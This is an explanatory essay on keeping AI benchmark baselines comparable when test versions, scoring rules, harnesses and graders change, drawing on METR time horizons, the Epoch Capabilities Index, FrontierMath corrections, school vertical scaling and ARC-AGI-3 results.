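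The comparison with available AI needs a much larger trial, because the difference is usually smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 60 people per group. For a rise from 25% to 30%, it needs about 1,250 per group. Hong's trial had 77 people in its larger group, and the groups in Anthropic's trial had at most ten.

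## Keeping baselines comparable when tests and settings change

GPT-6 Astra scores 61 on one version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, and 53 on version 4.3, released in September 2026. The scores differ because the index changed. A newer model that scored 57 on version 4.3 would be ahead of Astra, but someone comparing it with Astra's 61 would wrongly rank it behind.

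Developers may change a test because its questions have become too easy, some are faulty, or the software that runs it is out of date. To compare results from the old and new versions, someone has to link the two versions by working out which score on one corresponds to a given score on the other.

### Shared questions, shared systems and conversions

An evaluator can link two versions of a test by keeping some of the old questions in the new one. If new systems do better than old ones on these questions, the systems must have improved, and the evaluator can estimate how hard the rest of the new test is. This method fails if the old questions have leaked into training data. New systems then do too well on the shared questions, so the evaluator overestimates both the systems' ability and the difficulty of the new questions.

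The evaluator can instead run the same systems on both versions. The versions then don't need to share questions, but the old systems must still be available in their original form. With either method, the evaluator can publish a table or formula for converting old scores to new ones, for readers who can't run the tests themselves. The conversion is reliable only for the range of scores and the kinds of system used to create it. If chatbots and coding agents need different conversions, the two versions don't measure quite the same thing.

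When both versions have interval scales for the same ability, two shared systems are enough. If these systems score x₁ and x₂ on the old version and y₁ and y₂ on the new one, an old score x corresponds to

y = y₁ + (y₂ − y₁) × (x − x₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

One shared system isn't enough, because a new version can change both the zero and the unit. Astra's fall from 61 to 53 could mean that every model lost 8 points, which would make an old score of 20 a 12. It could also mean that every score shrank by the same percentage, which would make it 17.4.

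Suppose the two shared systems score 40 and 60 on the old version and should score 30 and 50 on the new one. The evaluator records 52 instead of 50 for the stronger system, because of bad luck or a fault in the run.

| Old score | Correct conversion | Conversion with the error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 41 | 1 |
| 60 | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| 80 | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| 100 | 90 | 96 | 6 |

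An error of e in y₂ changes every converted score by e × (x − x₁) / (x₂ − x₁), so it grows with distance from the other anchor. The best new systems usually lie beyond both anchors, where the error is largest. The error also carries over to later versions. If two successive links each stretch the unit by 10%, the total stretch is 21%. Using more than two shared systems reduces the error and makes it possible to check whether a straight line fits.

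### Three horizons for one model

METR has published three 50% time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5, although the model didn't change. The first, in December 2025, was 289 minutes (4 hours 49 minutes). *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reproduces METR's warning that its suite had too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit. METR raised the figure to 320 minutes in January 2026, then lowered it to 293 after a correction in March.

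METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) explains the January change. METR removed 15 of its 170 tasks, revised 53 and added 73, so only 102 of the new suite's 228 tasks were unchanged. It also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes with Vivaria and 270 with Inspect, so the new software lowered it by 7%. The new tasks raised the horizon by 19%, though both percentages include random variation between runs.

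The three figures for Opus 4.5 are close together compared with the margin of error, which ran from 170 to 729 minutes in January. Other models' figures changed more. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The horizon of Opus 4.5 is 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. Comparing the old figure for Opus 4.5 with the new one for GPT-5 would give 1.35. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the error in a single horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but this helps only if they took the same version of the test.

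METR's figures also show that a conversion based on two shared systems can be badly wrong. Horizons differ by multiples, so the formula should use their logarithms. Suppose the shared systems are GPT-5 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4, whose horizon fell from 5.4 minutes on the old suite to 3.5 on the new one. The formula then predicts a new horizon of 547 minutes for Opus 4.5, but METR measured 320. The choice of shared systems also affects the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of 122 minutes on the old suite and wasn't included in METR's January re-estimates. Its converted horizon would be 183 minutes using GPT-4 and GPT-5, but 120 using GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

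Measuring the old models again is safer than converting their scores, but METR did this for only 14 of 33 models. Companies had withdrawn some of the others, and some needed extensive changes to the harness. For GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, METR kept the old horizons and combined them with the new ones for later models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's horizon, and if they would have done the same for these three models, the combined trend understates long-run growth. For models released since 2023, which METR could compare on both suites, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up would come from the choice of tasks.

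The March correction fixed a statistical error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a penalty on steep success curves that had made every fitted curve too flat. Most tasks are shorter than a strong system's horizon, so a curve that falls too slowly reaches 50% too late and overstates the horizon. For weak systems, it understates the horizon. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less, so the error had exaggerated growth. Opus 4.5 ended within 2% of its original figure by coincidence, since the January and March changes had different causes.

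Other defensible choices would have changed the results more than the official new version did. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out lowers the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of this drop comes from the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at three of them, while Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half of its attempts at them. Leaked solutions could explain this, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also strong on other tasks of this type.

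### New values for old models

The Epoch Capabilities Index changes more gradually. Epoch AI estimates all models and benchmarks together, so new results can shift a model's value even if nobody has tested it again. The table compares values from an earlier edition with those from September 2026.

| Model | Earlier edition | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.8 | 126.2 | +0.4 |
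| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 | +0.4 |
| o3 | 146.8 | 147.1 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 | −0.9 |

These shifts are much smaller than the margins of error, but they matter more for the gaps between models. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 fell from 4.0 points to 3.1, or by 23%. A forecaster who took GPT-5's score from one edition and a later model's score from the other could mistake a revision for progress. Epoch also says it may revisit the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which could change every value. Anyone who quotes the index should therefore take all values from one edition and give its date.

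Correcting faulty questions improves a test but makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, to address errors in 42% of them. The hardest part, Tier 4, went from 50 problems to 43. Suppose a model got credit for 10 of the original 50, a score of 20%. If the corrected answers give it credit for five more, and seven problems it had failed are removed, it scores 15 out of 43, or 35%. Comparing its original 20% with a newer model's score on the corrected set would count those 15 percentage points as progress. The evaluator can avoid this by regrading the old model's stored answers where only the answer key was wrong, and by rerunning the model on any problems whose wording changed.

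### Joining tests of rising difficulty

Schools have long had to link tests of very different difficulty. A teacher would learn little about fourteen-year-olds from a mathematics test for eight-year-olds, so test makers write a separate one for each grade. They include some of the same questions in neighbouring grades' tests and use these shared questions to put scores from all the tests on one scale. This procedure, known as vertical scaling, is supposed to show how much children learn from year to year.

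The method used to join tests into one scale can determine whether the gap between strong and weak pupils seems to grow or shrink. On scales built with Thurstone's method, the spread of ability tended to grow with age. In the 1980s, American researchers found that on some scales built with item response theory, the spread shrank in the higher grades.

For example, suppose a weak pupil in the younger of two grades answers 20% of the shared questions correctly and a strong one answers 50%, while in the older grade the figures are 60% and 88%. The gap between weak and strong shrinks from 30 percentage points to 28, but in log-odds it grows from 1.39 to 1.59. Both comparisons use the same answers, so we can't tell whether the weak pupils are catching up without knowing which unit represents equal amounts of learning.

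Each join also adds its own error. If five joins in a row each shrink measured differences by 5%, a difference at the top of the scale looks 23% smaller than an equal difference at the bottom. The subject also changes along the scale, from arithmetic to algebra, so a pupil's growth from one end to the other is partly a comparison between two skills.

AI benchmarks form similar chains. The weakest models get almost nothing right on the newest tests, and the strongest get almost everything right on the oldest, so neither test alone can measure the gap between them. Evaluators have to link the tests through models of intermediate ability, which often come from a short period and have similar strengths. The tests' content also changes along the chain, so an apparent acceleration may come from how the tests were linked. This may be true of the Epoch index's result for 2024.

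AI evaluators can give a new test to an old model if someone has kept a copy, whereas schools can't test a fourteen-year-old as she was at eight. Evaluators could choose several freely downloadable models of different strengths, store them with the software they need, and run them on every new version of a test. These models would provide a lasting set of anchors that no company could withdraw.

### The harness as part of the baseline

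The same model can score very differently on the same test when the settings change. On 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is neutral between model providers, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Context management determines how much of a long game the model can still refer to when choosing its next move. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure.

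Astra can evidently do much better with software designed for it, but the difference of 37 percentage points can't be progress over time. For a customer who will use that software, 99.9% may be the more relevant score. But comparing it with a rival's score on the Standard harness would credit Astra for its harness as well as its ability. To compare the best that each company can offer, ARC Prize would have to test every model with a harness suited to it.

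*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) argues that an agent's rank applies to a whole configuration, which includes the model, prompts, tools, stopping rule, grader and budget. On the telephone-support tasks of τ²-bench, OpenAI's o4-mini scored between 42.1% and 98.9% across four run settings. In Huang's view, a claim about models alone requires testing several models with each harness and several harnesses with each model.

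Results also depend on the grader and the number of attempts. Human experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first among four agents on AgentRewardBench, a collection of recorded web tasks, but GPT-4o came first when GPT-4o-mini did the grading. On τ²-bench, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeds raised scores by 18 to 20 points over a single attempt.

Small leads are doubtful even between fixed configurations. Huang examined the 45 pairs among the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on 500 software problems from 12 projects. Huang counted each project equally and required a lead of at least 2 points that sampling error couldn't explain. Only 5 pairs had a stable winner. The evidence was too weak in 39, and in one the result depended on how much each project counted. No pair had a clear winner after a correction for making 45 comparisons at once. Live-SWE-agent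 with Claude 4.5 Opus led TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code by 79.2% to 78.8% on the original mix of problems, but trailed by 76.8% to 78.0% when every project counted equally.

Evaluators can either use the same harness for every model or choose one to suit each. METR takes the second approach, trying a new model on a small set of development tasks and choosing a suitable harness before the main test. This gives a better estimate of what the model can do, but part of a rise in time horizons may then come from better harnesses. A fixed harness avoids that problem but may underestimate a model trained to work with different tools. The best solution is to publish both results, as ARC Prize did for Astra, and to compare each only with results of the same kind.

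### Checking a rise from 0.5% to 62.7%

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at the benchmark's release in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. A reader told that the best score rose this much in under six months might conclude that AI systems became 125 times as capable at unfamiliar games.

Even a slight change in the zero point changes that ratio greatly. ARC Prize's revisions to the scoring rule moved AI scores by about half a percentage point, as much as the starting score itself. If the starting score were 1.0% instead of 0.5%, the ratio would be 63, while the rise in percentage points would hardly change. A score near zero also doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 had almost no relevant ability.

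The rise itself is less sensitive to changes in the human reference. If the players who set that reference had needed 10% fewer actions on every level, scores would fall by up to 19%, because the scoring rule uses a squared ratio. Astra would still score at least 51%.

Leaving out the squaring changes the spacing of the scores but doesn't remove the rise either. Because of the limit on actions, a completed level scores at least 4% with squaring and 20% without it. Without squaring, Opus 4.6's score would therefore be at most 2.5%, while Astra's would be at least 58%, even after allowing for the bonus for playing faster than people.

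However, the size of the step does depend on the spacing. In percentage points, the rise since March is larger than the difference between Astra's two harnesses (62.2 against 37.2), but in log-odds it is smaller (5.8 against 6.4). So we can't tell from the scores alone whether six months of new models made more difference than a change of software on a single day.

A change of harness is the most serious threat to the claim. If OpenAI's context management added 37 points for Astra, a harness designed for Opus 4.6 might also have raised the March score. Anyone making the comparison should therefore use the Standard harness for both scores and say so. Companies could also practise on the public games after March, which would raise scores without an equal gain on other kinds of unfamiliar problems.

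The cap on unfinished games means that Astra must have completed at least 62.7% of the levels, with later levels counting more, while Opus 4.6 had completed at most an eighth. That increase between March and September 2026, on ARC Prize's like-for-like comparison, is the part of the claim that holds regardless of the squaring or exactly how fast people play.
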